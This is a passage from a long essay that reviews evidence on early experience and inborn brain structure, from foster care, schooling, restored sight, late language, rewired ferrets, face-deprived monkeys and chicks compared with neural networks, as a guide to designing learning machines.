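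After allowing for scores too low for the test to measure, Humphreys and colleagues estimate that foster care gave children a 9-point IQ advantage at age 18. Only 95 of the original children were tested, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The evidence for a lasting effect is stronger when all the ages are combined. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* pools the results from 30 months to 18 years and finds an IQ advantage of 0.39 standard deviations, with no sign that the benefits of foster care faded as the children grew up. Gains from programmes meant to raise children's test scores usually fade.

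### Why the draw matters

Researchers had studied children in institutions for decades before the Bucharest trial. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reviews this work and finds that children adopted at older ages generally had lower IQs. Longer deprivation could explain this, but so could the choices of adoptive parents. If parents tended to pick the healthiest and most responsive babies, the children left behind would have scored lower even without any harm from the institution.

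Drawing slips from a hat rules out this explanation, because a child's health, charm or genes cannot influence the draw. The two groups can still differ by chance, but the margin of error accounts for that. Random assignment also deals with the problem that made twin studies hard to interpret, because any genetic differences between the two groups' families are also due to chance.

The researchers let the authorities move children in either group. By 54 months, only 20 of the 68 children assigned to care as usual were still in an institution, and by age 18 all but 13 had moved to a family. The researchers still counted every child in the group assigned by the draw, because regrouping them would have reintroduced selection bias if the brighter children had left the institutions first. The trial therefore compares early foster care with a mixture of long institutional care and later family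 care, so it probably understates the harm of a whole childhood in an institution.

The random assignment did not include the children who had never lived in an institution. At 18 they scored about 21 points higher than the foster care group, but they had also weighed almost 600 grams more at birth, and their parents may have differed in health, prenatal care and genes. The trial therefore cannot measure how much of that gap comes from the first two years of deprivation.

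### Earlier placement and later results

Children who entered foster care before 18 months had an average developmental quotient of 94 at 42 months, while those who entered after 24 months averaged 80. However, the children placed earlier had also spent longer with a family by then. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared children who had spent similar periods in foster care, about 16 to 18 months. Those placed at around 12 months averaged 89.6 and those placed at around 27 months averaged 83.1. This difference suggests that earlier placement helps, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

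At age 18, each month of delay was still associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower, again at the edge of statistical significance. In the pooled analysis, which combined IQ with physical growth and brain activity, the association with age at placement had largely disappeared by age 16. By then, whether a child had stayed with the original foster family mattered more, although families may also have found it harder to keep children with more difficulties. These results suggest that earlier placement is better, but they don't establish a deadline. Every child in the foster care group had a family by 33 months, so the trial can't compare them with children placed at age 5 or 10.

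Foster care helped some abilities more than others. At 18, the foster care group scored 11 points higher in verbal comprehension and 6 points higher in perceptual reasoning, though with so few participants the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. *Reduced Working Memory Mediates the Link between Early Institutional Rearing and Symptoms* reports that at 12 the two groups did equally well on tests of working memory, planning and switching between rules.

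More recent results are similarly mixed. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of everyday skills such as communication and self-care. At nearly 19, the foster care group performed like typical 15-year-olds and the care-as-usual group like 12-year-olds. *Early neglect may disrupt how the brain fine-tunes itself during adolescence* (Setionago, 2026) reports lasting differences in how the institutionalised children's brain activity matured. These differences were associated with poorer attention and self-control, and foster care did not erase them. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026) has the oldest participants, with an average age of 22.6, but it covers physical health and not cognition.

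Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care in early childhood, which they rated from videos of each child with a caregiver, could explain 49 percent of the effect of foster care on IQ at 18. How securely the child was attached to the caregiver could explain 71 percent. These shares overlap, and neither quality of care nor security of attachment was assigned at random. A livelier child may draw more attention from adults, and the foster families may also have provided better food and schools than the institutions did.

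If responsive care is the main cause, the trial complicates Bostrom's view that sensory input is easy to supply. The children in institutions had working eyes and ears, and by LeCun's way of counting they received about as many bytes of sensory input as other children. But they lacked people who answered their babbling and followed their gaze. A camera and a microphone cannot supply those responses, though Bostrom expected his machine to learn by interacting with adults.

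### An extra year of school

Institutional neglect is far outside most children's experience. Schooling is a better guide to the effects of ordinary experience, but children who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate its effect.

In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 participants, from studies that had tried to avoid this problem. Studies that adjusted for an intelligence test taken before the difference in schooling arose found a gain of about 1 IQ point per additional year of education. Those that used changes in the law that forced pupils to stay in school longer found about 2 points. Those that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling,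 found about 5 points. The average across all three methods was about 3.4 points.

The cut-off studies tested children who were still at school, whereas many of the people in the other studies were adults, so part of the 5 points may reflect recently practised skills. Nobody knows whether the gains from successive years accumulate, so a gain of 3.4 points per year does not show that twelve years of school add 41 points.

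More recently, Nicholas Judd and Rogier Kievit tested whether an extra year of school has a lasting effect on brain structure. In 1972, Britain raised the school leaving age from 15 to 16. Judd and Kievit compared brain scans of thousands of UK Biobank volunteers born just before and just after the cutoff date for the new rule. They found no lasting effect on the size or thickness of brain regions. Schooling must change something in the brain, since people remember what they learned, but the changes are probably in connections too fine for a scanner to detect.

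### Sight restored late

Some babies are born with cataracts, clouded lenses that let light through but obscure nearly all shapes. In rich countries surgeons usually remove them within months, but many children in rural India have waited years. The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha founded Project Prakash, which finds such children, arranges their surgery and then studies how they learn to see.

In 2011, Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues tested five of these children, aged 8 to 17, within two days of surgery. Each child looked at a toy block and then had to pick it out by sight from a pair. They were right 92 percent of the time. When they had felt the first block instead of seeing it, they were right 58 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The philosopher William Molyneux had asked Locke in the seventeenth century whether a newly sighted person could recognise by sight a shape known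 by touch. These children evidently could not, but some of those the team could retest had learned to do it within about a week. By then they had been able to see for perhaps 100 waking hours, compared with the 16,000 LeCun counted for a four-year-old.

Sinha's group also showed nine newly sighted children two equal lines drawn across a picture of converging rails. Most people see the upper line as longer, and a common explanation is that they have learned from experience that converging lines recede into the distance. The children saw the illusion within two days of surgery. The illusion seems more likely to come from wiring that needs little or no experience of perspective, though the children might have learned this rule extraordinarily fast.

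Other abilities took months. At first, the children often saw one object as several, divided wherever the colour or brightness changed. Movement helped them, because the parts of an object move together, and they gradually learned to group the parts of still objects too. They also took months to become good at telling faces from other patterns.

The children never fully regained fine detail vision, and most still had poor eyesight long after surgery, although sensitivity to faint contrasts improved in about half of one group. Even much shorter deprivation can have lasting effects. In Canada, Daphne Maurer and colleagues studied people who had cataract treatment between 2 and 6 months of age. Years later, they still had trouble telling apart faces that differed only in the spacing of the eyes and mouth.

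These studies involve few children, and doctors cannot always tell how much a child saw before surgery. Many of the children's eyes also move involuntarily, which blurs the image. Some of the lasting loss may therefore come from the eyes instead of the brain.

### Critical periods, triggers and content

A *critical period* is a time in development when a circuit needs a certain kind of experience to develop normally, and after which the same experience has much less effect. If the effect declines gradually or can be partly restored, researchers often call it a *sensitive period*. The Prakash children's poor eyesight suggests a critical period for seeing fine detail, but their rapid progress in matching touch to sight shows that there is no single critical period for all of vision.

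Animal research has partly explained how critical periods start and end. In mice, the critical period for combining input from the two eyes begins when certain neurons that inhibit their neighbours mature. Researchers can start it early with a drug that strengthens this inhibition. Later, a mesh of proteins forms around these neurons and helps to end the period. Researchers have partly reopened the period in adult rats by dissolving the mesh. Experience also affects the timing, since the period lasts longer in animals raised in the dark. But the neurons, the mesh and the rules for when they appear come from the genome, so a critical period is partly a product of inborn structure.

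A circuit can fail without experience even if experience did not build it. A laptop is useless without either electricity or software, but only the software determines what it does. Experience can also play different roles in the brain. *Triggering* experience sets off development that the genome has prepared, *maintaining* experience keeps a working circuit from deteriorating, and *instructive* experience determines what the circuit ends up containing. Deprivation does damage in all three cases, so the damage alone cannot show which role experience played.

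Replacing an experience with a different one is a better test of whether it instructs development or only triggers it. A child who hears Japanese instead of English learns Japanese, so the input must have supplied the vocabulary. If very different surroundings all lead to equally sharp eyesight, the light was needed but supplied little of the visual system's design. A trigger may carry only one bit of information, such as whether patterned light has arrived.

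A designer who supplies instructive input has to get the content right, and cameras, microphones and libraries record content well. When the input is a trigger, most of the difficulty is in building the structure that responds to it.

### A first language learned late

Language deprivation in deaf children provides a natural version of the replacement test. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who usually don't know a sign language when the child is born. If the child can't hear enough to learn a spoken language and nobody signs, the child may reach school age, or even adolescence, without a full language. These children see normally and usually have families who care for them, so researchers can study the effects of missing language apart from the general neglect found in the Bucharest institutions.

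In the 1980s, Elissa Newport tested deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language from birth, from the age of 4 to 6, or after the age of 12. All three groups had mastered basic word order. But even after decades of signing, those who had started later made more mistakes with the changes in a verb's form that express, for example, how something moves.

Rachel Mayberry and colleagues then asked whether late signers had difficulty because they started signing late or because they lacked an earlier language. In 2002 they compared two groups of deaf adults who had all begun to sign between the ages of roughly 9 and 15. One group had been born hearing and had learned to speak before losing their hearing. The other had been born deaf and had experienced little language of any kind before learning to sign. The group that had once spoken understood complex signed sentences far better. Similarly,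 deaf adults who had learned a sign language in infancy later learned English grammar about as well as hearing people who had grown up with another spoken language, while those without an early language did badly.

Spoken English and American Sign Language have different words and grammars, and one is heard while the other is seen. Learning English early could therefore have taught these people very little of the content of American Sign Language, yet it made them much better at learning it. The most natural explanation is that early experience with almost any language triggers or maintains a general ability to process grammar. An early language might also teach general lessons, such as that sentences have parts, and the people without one may have had worse schooling. Either way, the lasting benefit of early language is not mainly knowledge of a particular language.

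### What the Nicaraguan children added

A deaf child without access to a language usually invents gestures to communicate with the family, a system that linguists call *homesign*. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little more than homesign, because they rarely met one another. In 1977 a special school opened in Managua and brought together dozens of deaf children, and later hundreds. The teachers tried to teach them to lip-read and speak Spanish, with little success. The children pooled their gestures in the playground and on the buses. Younger children who arrived later learned this shared system from the older ones and changed it, and it became Nicaraguan Sign Language.

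Because the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language were still alive, researchers could compare them with later generations of signers. In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while speaking Spanish usually showed the rolling and the descent together, with one spiralling hand movement. The first generation of signers mostly did the same. Those who had joined the signing community later, as young children, more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down.

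Separate signs resemble the event less, but the signer can recombine them to describe rolling up a hill or sliding down one. All spoken languages combine separate units in this way. The later children had seen mostly undivided movements from the people around them, so their habit of dividing them must have come largely from how they learned. By the replacement test, this systematic difference between input and output is good evidence of an inductive bias.

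Some researchers doubt that this bias is specific to language. Simon Kirby and colleagues had adults learn a small artificial language, then taught each new participant whatever the previous one had produced. After several rounds, random strings of syllables had turned into a system with reusable parts, though nobody was trying to design one. Passing a language through many learners with limited memory may therefore favour reusable parts without any inborn grammar. Spanish, hearing people's gestures and occasional contact with foreign signers also had some influence on the Nicaraguan children.

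A child alone could not have produced the sign language that emerged in Managua. Homesigners who never join a deaf community develop some consistent signs and word order, but not as rich a language. A designer may thus need to copy fairly little from these children, namely a preference for dividing and recombining signals and a strong drive to communicate. But these traits would need a group of learners and more than one generation to produce such a language.

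## Rewired ferrets and monkeys reared without faces

Researchers can also do the replacement test surgically, by sending the signals of one sense to the part of the cortex that normally handles another. If that part then works in a new way, its function must depend heavily on its input. Bostrom relied most on such results when he argued that the brain's inborn design is probably small. He cited ferrets whose auditory cortex received visual input, rats with transplanted cortex, and blind people who read Braille with their visual cortex.

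### Sending sight to the auditory cortex

In a normal ferret, fibres from the retina run to a relay in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and other fibres carry the signals on to the visual cortex. Signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through a different relay in the thalamus. Ferrets are born before the fibres from the thalamus have entered the cortex, so surgeons can change what input a cortical area will receive before any arrives.

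Mriganka Sur's group introduced the operation in ferrets in 1988. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, performed it one day after birth. They destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many retinal fibres end, and cut off the auditory relay from its normal input. As a result, some of the retinal fibres grew into the relay. They left the relay's connections to the auditory cortex intact.

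When the ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them striped patterns and recorded from their auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at one angle, and neighbouring neurons mostly prefer similar angles. At points called pinwheels, all the angles meet like the spokes of a wheel. Long sideways connections link patches of neurons that prefer the same angle. The rewired auditory cortex had developed all of these features to some degree.

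| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' selectivity for angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response detected |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | – |
| Patches linked to one injection site | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of sideways connections | High | Intermediate | Low |

The neurons were thus as well tuned as in visual cortex, but the map was coarser and less regular. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that the connections between the two hemispheres also changed. But the auditory relay kept its normal arrangement of cells, according to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, although the retinal fibres inside it separated according to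 which eye they came from, as they would in the visual relay.

Recordings cannot show whether a ferret treats such activity as light or as sound. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested this in ferrets they had rewired in only one hemisphere. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field, so the researchers could train the ferrets through the normal hemisphere to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. They then showed a light where only the rewired hemisphere could receive it. The ferrets went to the light spout, even after the researchers destroyed what was left of the normal visual pathway on that side. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to the light. Using the rewired pathway, the ferrets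 could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though they could not resolve stripes as fine as they could with normal vision.

### Transplants and Braille

In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted visual cortex from rat embryos into the area of newborn rats' cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. That area normally contains barrels, clusters of cells that each correspond to one whisker, and barrels formed in the transplanted tissue too. Bostrom took this to mean that visual cortex can take over functions of the touch area, but Schlaggar and O'Leary examined only anatomy and did not test whether the rats could feel anything with the transplant. The incoming fibres from the thalamus are already arranged in the layout of the whiskers, and the barrels may simply reflect that layout.

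In the 1990s, researchers found that the visual cortex of people blind from an early age becomes active when they read Braille. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues then tested whether this activity affects behaviour by disrupting the area with magnetic pulses while blind people read. The readers made about twice as many errors as when the pulses went into the air. A few years later, doctors described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch seemed normal.

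### Does the cortex really change its function?

Many neuroscientists describe these cases as reorganisation, in which one part of the cortex takes over the work of another. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that this never happens, even early in life. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens connections, but deny that it can make an area perform a new kind of computation. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives new input, computes something from it that the same area cannot compute in a normal animal, and affects behaviour by doing so.

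They grant that the ferrets' auditory cortex received new input and developed a new kind of map. But the ferrets only had to detect a light to go to the right spout, and they didn't need the map of angles for that. They therefore explain the behaviour by a generic operation that the auditory and visual cortex share, and point out that Sur and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the ferrets could also discriminate between stripes. Rewired hamsters even learned to tell visual patterns apart without a visual cortex, but not if they had lost the auditory cortex as well. Still, nobody has shown that an animal uses the new map of angles. The visual input was also not wholly new to the auditory cortex. Sharma and colleagues detected no response to visual patterns there in two normal ferrets, but *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex*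 reports individual neurons in that area that respond to light. These neurons are probably too scattered to show up in the imaging that Sharma and colleagues used.

Makin and Krakauer have a stronger case on Braille. Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex disrupted blind people's Braille reading more than pulses over the area for touch in the reading hand, which would be strange if the visual cortex merely assisted the sense of touch. Later experiments found that such pulses also interfere with blind people's processing of word meanings, and the pulses can affect distant parts of the brain. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch activate a region that normally responds to printed words, so the region can evidently handle touch without blindness. When sighted volunteers wore blindfolds for five days while learning Braille, their visual cortex began to respond to touch, then stopped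 within a day of the blindfolds coming off. Long new connections could hardly have grown and disappeared so fast, so the volunteers must have been using existing ones.

Deaf cats show that a brain area can keep its function while switching to a different sense. They are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of vision and at detecting movement. When researchers cooled a part of the auditory cortex that normally locates sounds, temporarily switching it off, the cats lost their advantage in locating visual targets. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first arrive, did not affect their vision. In the rewired ferrets, the primary auditory cortex was essential for responding to light, probably because the surgery supplied it directly with visual signals, which deafness alone does not do.

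Bostrom also used early brain damage as an example, and Makin and Krakauer are less optimistic about this too. Most babies who have a stroke around birth develop lifelong disabilities. Language sometimes recovers well after damage to the left hemisphere, but the corresponding areas on the right already help to process language in healthy people, so the recovery depends on areas that closely resemble the lost ones. Makin and Krakauer also note that cortex reassigned to other senses should be of little use for vision, yet children who were blind until surgery can see some things straight away.

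Marina Bedny, who studies people born blind and had earlier called human cortex "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, makes the most direct opposing case. In 2024 she, Elizabeth Saccone and Mengyu Tian reviewed evidence that parts of the visual cortex in blind people respond to grammar and numbers. The responses are stronger for sentences with more complicated structure, even when the sounds are much the same. Parsing a sentence is hard to describe as the usual work of visual cortex with a different input. Bedny and her colleagues suggest that the visual cortex already has connections from areas for reasoning and language, and that these dominate its development when it receives no input from the eyes. Makin and Krakauer, responding to earlier claims of this kind, argue that the tasks have many confounds and that the evidence for the primary visual cortex is not decisive.

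Newer evidence on adults favours Makin. In 2025 her group published brain scans of three people, taken before and after each lost an arm. The map of the missing hand had hardly changed, although textbooks commonly say that the neighbouring face area expands into it. But an adult's map could be fixed even if an infant's is not, so this does not settle the dispute about development.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both think that existing connections limit what an area can become, but they differ over how wide the range is. The ferret results show that sensory areas can do similar things with very different inputs, so a designer may need only one basic circuit for all the sensory areas. The results leave open whether that circuit would also work for planning or language. As Makin and Krakauer point out, nobody knows what would happen if visual input went to the prefrontal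 cortex, the area at the front of the brain involved in planning.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

Rewiring changes which sense a brain area serves. Rearing an animal without exposure to one category of objects is a subtler test, because its senses and their connections remain normal. Faces are a good category to withhold because adult monkeys and people have small brain regions that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. In monkeys, these *face patches* lie along a groove in the temporal lobe, in nearly the same places in every animal, and many researchers have taken this consistency as a sign that the patches are inborn.

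Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see a face, and compared them with four that lived among other monkeys. The staff who raised the three wore welders' masks. They played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and furry surrogates, which hung in the cages and moved when the monkeys did. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. The three saw no pictures of faces until they were more than 90 days old, and after that only during tests, which took at most two hours a week and included few faces.

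Brain scans showed four or five stable face patches in each of the normally reared monkeys. In the three raised without seeing faces, the patches were weak, shifted from one session to the next, or did not appear. The same parts of the brain still responded to faces, but less than to hands or other objects. Regions for bodies and scenes were in their usual places, and so was the map of the visual field. The regions for hands were larger than normal. They averaged about 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normally reared monkeys. The deprived monkeys had seen plenty of hands, both their own and the gloved hands of the staff.

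The researchers also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 photographs that contained both faces and hands. All four normally reared monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The normal monkeys preferred faces before they had face patches, so the patches cannot have caused the preference.

The deprived monkeys could also have been born with face patches and lost them through lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues consider this unlikely because normal newborns have no face patches. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four normally reared infants, two of them from 10 days old to more than two years. The patches emerged gradually over the first five or six months, so an inborn patch would have to be undetectable at birth and disappear before scans could detect it. But scans can miss a weak bias in the connections,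 and some accounts of inborn face processing require only such a bias. Experience with faces may also have to come early. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by the same group, reports that the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal ones, even though the monkeys eventually saw faces.

An earlier experiment seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months. He reported that they still preferred photographs of faces and could tell individual faces apart. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they became good at telling apart faces of that kind and had difficulty with the other. The review *Face processing in animal models* takes this as evidence of an inborn response to faces. Arcaro and colleagues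 object that the deprived monkeys' preference for faces and ability to tell them apart were not statistically significant, whereas those of the control monkeys were.

A real effect can miss significance when only a few animals are tested. The monkeys raised by masked staff may also have had an early preference for faces, because nobody tested them before 90 days. Human newborns turn towards face-like patterns, and this tendency weakens within a couple of months. A monkey could have a similar tendency at birth and lose it if it sees no faces.

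Sugita's monkeys would not have needed an inborn template of a face to tell faces apart. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture with a face from the training images of AlexNet, an artificial network that classifies pictures. The network could still tell faces apart, and some of its units came to respond selectively to faces, though less exclusively than after normal training. Practice at seeing other things apparently teaches much of what is needed to tell faces apart.

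### Face regions in babies and blind adults

Researchers cannot raise human babies among masked adults, but they can scan babies' brains early. Scans of babies aged about 5 months, published in 2017, showed regions that responded more to faces than to scenes, but Arcaro and colleagues point out that these regions responded just as strongly to objects. In 2022, Heather Kosakowski and colleagues used a better scanning coil with babies aged 2 to 9 months and found regions that responded more to faces than to objects, as well as regions selective for bodies and for scenes. Recordings of brain waves suggest that these responses develop more slowly, with a distinct response to faces from about 4 to 6 months and to limbs and places a couple of months later.

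In 2026, Cliona O'Doherty, Rhodri Cusack and colleagues published the largest study of this kind so far. They scanned about 130 awake two-month-olds looking at pictures from twelve categories, such as cats, birds and trees. The patterns of activity in the babies' visual cortex already differed by category. Two-month-olds can't yet use language or handle objects, so these distinctions are unlikely to depend on either. The result isn't evidence that the distinctions are inborn, though, because by two months a baby has been awake for some 500 hours, often with a face close by. Some of the newly sighted children in Project Prakash learned to match touch to sight in about 100 hours.

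Studying people blind from birth is a better test of whether the regions need *visual* experience. In sighted people, a region near the back of the brain responds to pictures of bodies. Makin and Krakauer describe experiments in which the same region in blind people responded when they felt models of hands. In another experiment, sounds associated with different kinds of things produced patterns of activity in blind people's visual cortex that resembled those pictures produce in sighted people. In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues gave blind people 3D-printed faces to feel. Touching the faces activated roughly the place where sighted people have a face region.

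Blind people have a face region, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the monkey experiment, that the region develops only in those who see faces. Monkeys and people may differ, but a more natural explanation is that the region needs experience of faces through some sense. Blind people touch faces, hear people speak and talk about faces. The monkeys could hear others and presumably touch their own faces, but they had no one else's face to interact with. It is not known whether this difference explains the results.

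### How a region can have a fixed place but learned contents

Arcaro and colleagues propose that the face region develops through experience, but appears in almost the same place in everyone because an inborn map of the retina guides where it forms. No inborn idea of a face is needed in their account. The visual cortex is retinotopic at birth, meaning that neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the cortex. This holds even in the areas that will later recognise objects, so some parts of these areas receive input mainly from the centre of gaze and others from the edges. A young monkey learns that faces matter and looks straight at them, so faces mostly activate the part for the centre of gaze. The connections there strengthen with use and gradually specialise in faces. Scenes fill the whole field of view, so the regions for scenes form in the part for the edges.

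Other evidence suggests that such a region can learn almost any content. Young monkeys trained intensively on artificial symbols developed regions for symbols, and people who can read have a region for printed words. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so natural selection can't have produced a region specifically for it.

Long-range connections might explain why someone who has never seen has a face region, which the direction of gaze cannot explain. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age 5, before they could read, and again at 8. They could predict where each child's word region would appear from the connections at 5. In 2020 Frederik Kamps and colleagues scanned newborns with an average age of 27 days and found that activity in the future face regions already rose and fell together. The future scene regions formed a separate group. The newborns had seen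 some faces by then, so these links may not be entirely inborn. But if they mostly are, a face region could form wherever the cortex has good connections both to a suitable sense and to areas that process information about other people.

Chemical gradients guide the fibres of the inborn map to roughly the right places, and spontaneous activity then corrects the details. Before an animal's eyes open, or before birth in primates, neurons in the retina fire in bursts, called *retinal waves*, that spread slowly across it. Neurons that are close together fire at nearly the same time, and distant ones usually do not. If the learning rule strengthens connections that are active together, a target neuron will keep its fibres from neighbouring points and lose those from distant ones, which sharpens the map. In mice with a mutation that disrupts the waves, the map stays blurred even though the chemical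 gradients are intact.

Retinal waves can in effect provide the visual system with training data about motion, as well as position, before an animal has seen anything. In 2021 Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported that, shortly before a mouse's eyes open, the waves mostly travel in the direction that the scene will move across the retina when the mouse walks forward. When the researchers disrupted this pattern, neurons that detect the direction of movement worked less well at eye opening.

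A ferret's eyes open about a month after birth, so for the first weeks after the operation the auditory cortex received mainly spontaneous activity from the retina and responses to the dim light that passed through the closed eyelids. Sharma and colleagues conclude that patterned activity can instruct the cortex, but some of that activity arose spontaneously in the retina rather than from anything the ferret saw.

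### How uniform is the cortex?

The ferret experiments fit an older idea that Bostrom also used. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex repeats one basic circuit and its areas differ mainly in what they connect to. Two years later, researchers counted the neurons in narrow strips through the full depth of the cortex. They found nearly the same number in most areas of several species, but more than twice as many in the primary visual cortex of primates.

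Later counts found more variation, and the neurons themselves also differ greatly between areas. In macaques, a typical neuron in the prefrontal cortex has more than ten times as many spines, the small bumps that receive most incoming signals, as a similar neuron in the primary visual cortex. The layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus is thick in sensory areas and barely visible in the area that controls movement. Some of these differences could result from different input during development, but the genes that set the borders of areas are active before any sensory input arrives.

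A designer could still save a great deal of work by using one circuit throughout and varying a few properties, such as its size or number of connections. Bostrom's claim that the cortex is a general-purpose learner holds up fairly well if it means that experience supplies most of what a sensory area represents, but poorly if it means that any area can learn any function or that the cortex needs little help to learn. Sur's group rerouted some fibres from the retina, but normal development still built the retina with its waves, the thalamus, the ordered connections to the cortex, the learning rule and the drives that made a ferret care about a reward at a spout. A designer who starts with an empty network would have to provide a substitute for each of these before the general-purpose part could learn to see.

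## Neural networks given the experience of a chick or a child

In most comparisons between animals and artificial networks, the two differ in both inborn structure and experience. For example, a network that names objects in photographs has usually trained on more than a million of them, while a newly hatched chick may have seen only one room. A fairer test gives the network and the animal the same experience and the same task. If the network still does worse, either it lacks some useful inborn structure or the researchers failed to copy part of the animal's experience.

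If the network does as well as the animal, the experience must contain enough information for a learner with that network's structure to solve the problem. The animal may still have solved it in another way. The network also has built-in structure, because someone chose its layout and learning rule.

### A chick's first object

Chicks are good subjects because they can walk and feed themselves on their first day, so researchers can raise them without a parent and control everything they see. They also imprint, becoming attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life, although inborn preferences influence which one. If a chick stays close to this object, researchers take this as a sign that the chick recognises it.

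In 2013 Justin Wood published an experiment in which he hatched chicks in darkness. Wearing night-vision goggles, he carried each chick to its own white chamber, 66 centimetres long and 42 wide. Screens on two opposite walls alternately showed a single virtual object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. The chamber contained nothing else except food and water.

After a week, Wood began to test whether the chicks recognised their object from other angles. Once an hour, one screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new, while the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. The unfamiliar object appeared in the pose in which the chick had always seen its own, so a chick that only compared images would often choose the wrong one. Wood counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object.

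Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that 87 percent of the chicks recognised their object across the new views. Wood and Wood (2015) report in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that chicks can do this after seeing only three images of an object, each turned 15 degrees from the last. Justin Wood originally concluded that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects from any angle.

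### Networks in a copy of the chamber

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested that conclusion in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual agent with a camera on its head around it. They recorded up to 80,000 small images for each rearing condition and trained networks on these images alone.

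The networks learned without labels. Some used a learning rule that relies on time, since whatever is in front of a chick now will probably still be there a moment later. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for images less than a third of a second apart more similar, and the lists for other images less similar. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, calculate the error for each image as

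error = −ln [(e^(2a) + e^(2b)) ÷ (sum of e^(2s) over all the other images in the batch)],

where s is the similarity between the image and another one, from −1 to 1, and a and b are its similarities to the next two images. Suppose the batch contains ten other images. If the network finds all ten equally similar, the error is −ln(2/10), or 1.61. If it gives the next two images a similarity of 1 and the other eight a similarity of 0, the error falls to 0.43. The network adjusts its connections to reduce this error.

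After training each network, the researchers froze it and added a simple classifier, which learned from labelled examples to tell the two objects apart using the network's lists of numbers. They trained the classifier on 11 ranges of viewpoints and tested it on the twelfth, where guessing would score 50 percent.

| Network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
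| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1% | 80.3% |

All three are *convolutional networks*, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and the network applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image. This layout imitates the visual cortex, so adding layers gives the network more built-in structure. The largest network did fairly well before training and gained little from it, while the smaller ones gained much more. So on this task, learning could make up for missing structure.

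Pandey and colleagues also tested transformers, a more general type of network without this spatial layout. The transformers matched or exceeded the chicks' performance, though in the 2023 experiments they scored about 7 points below a convolutional network with the same learning rule. Most of the networks that used time as a learning signal also did well or poorly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

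Wood and his colleagues now reject his original conclusion. They argue that the chick inherits general machinery for learning from sequences of images and uses it to learn to recognise objects. This machinery is still inborn structure, but much less specific than an inborn object recogniser. In other experiments that support this view, chicks recognised an object poorly if it had moved too fast or too jerkily while they were learning, which would make sense if chicks link each view to the next.

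However, the classifier had an advantage over the chicks because it learned from labels and from 11 ranges of viewpoints instead of one. With only one range, it still did better than chance. The researchers also measured how accurately a network trained without labels could reconstruct pictures of each object. On average, the convolutional network reconstructed the familiar object slightly better. The reported statistics imply that, given one random picture of each object, the familiar one would have the smaller error only about 57 percent of the time.

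Some of what chicks expect of objects may not come from experience. Researchers raised chicks in a virtual world where objects teleported while out of view. The chicks saw thousands of these events and never saw an object reappear where it should, yet they behaved like normally reared chicks, as if hidden objects stay where they are. A network that simply fits its experience would probably learn the opposite.

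### How much data does a chick get?

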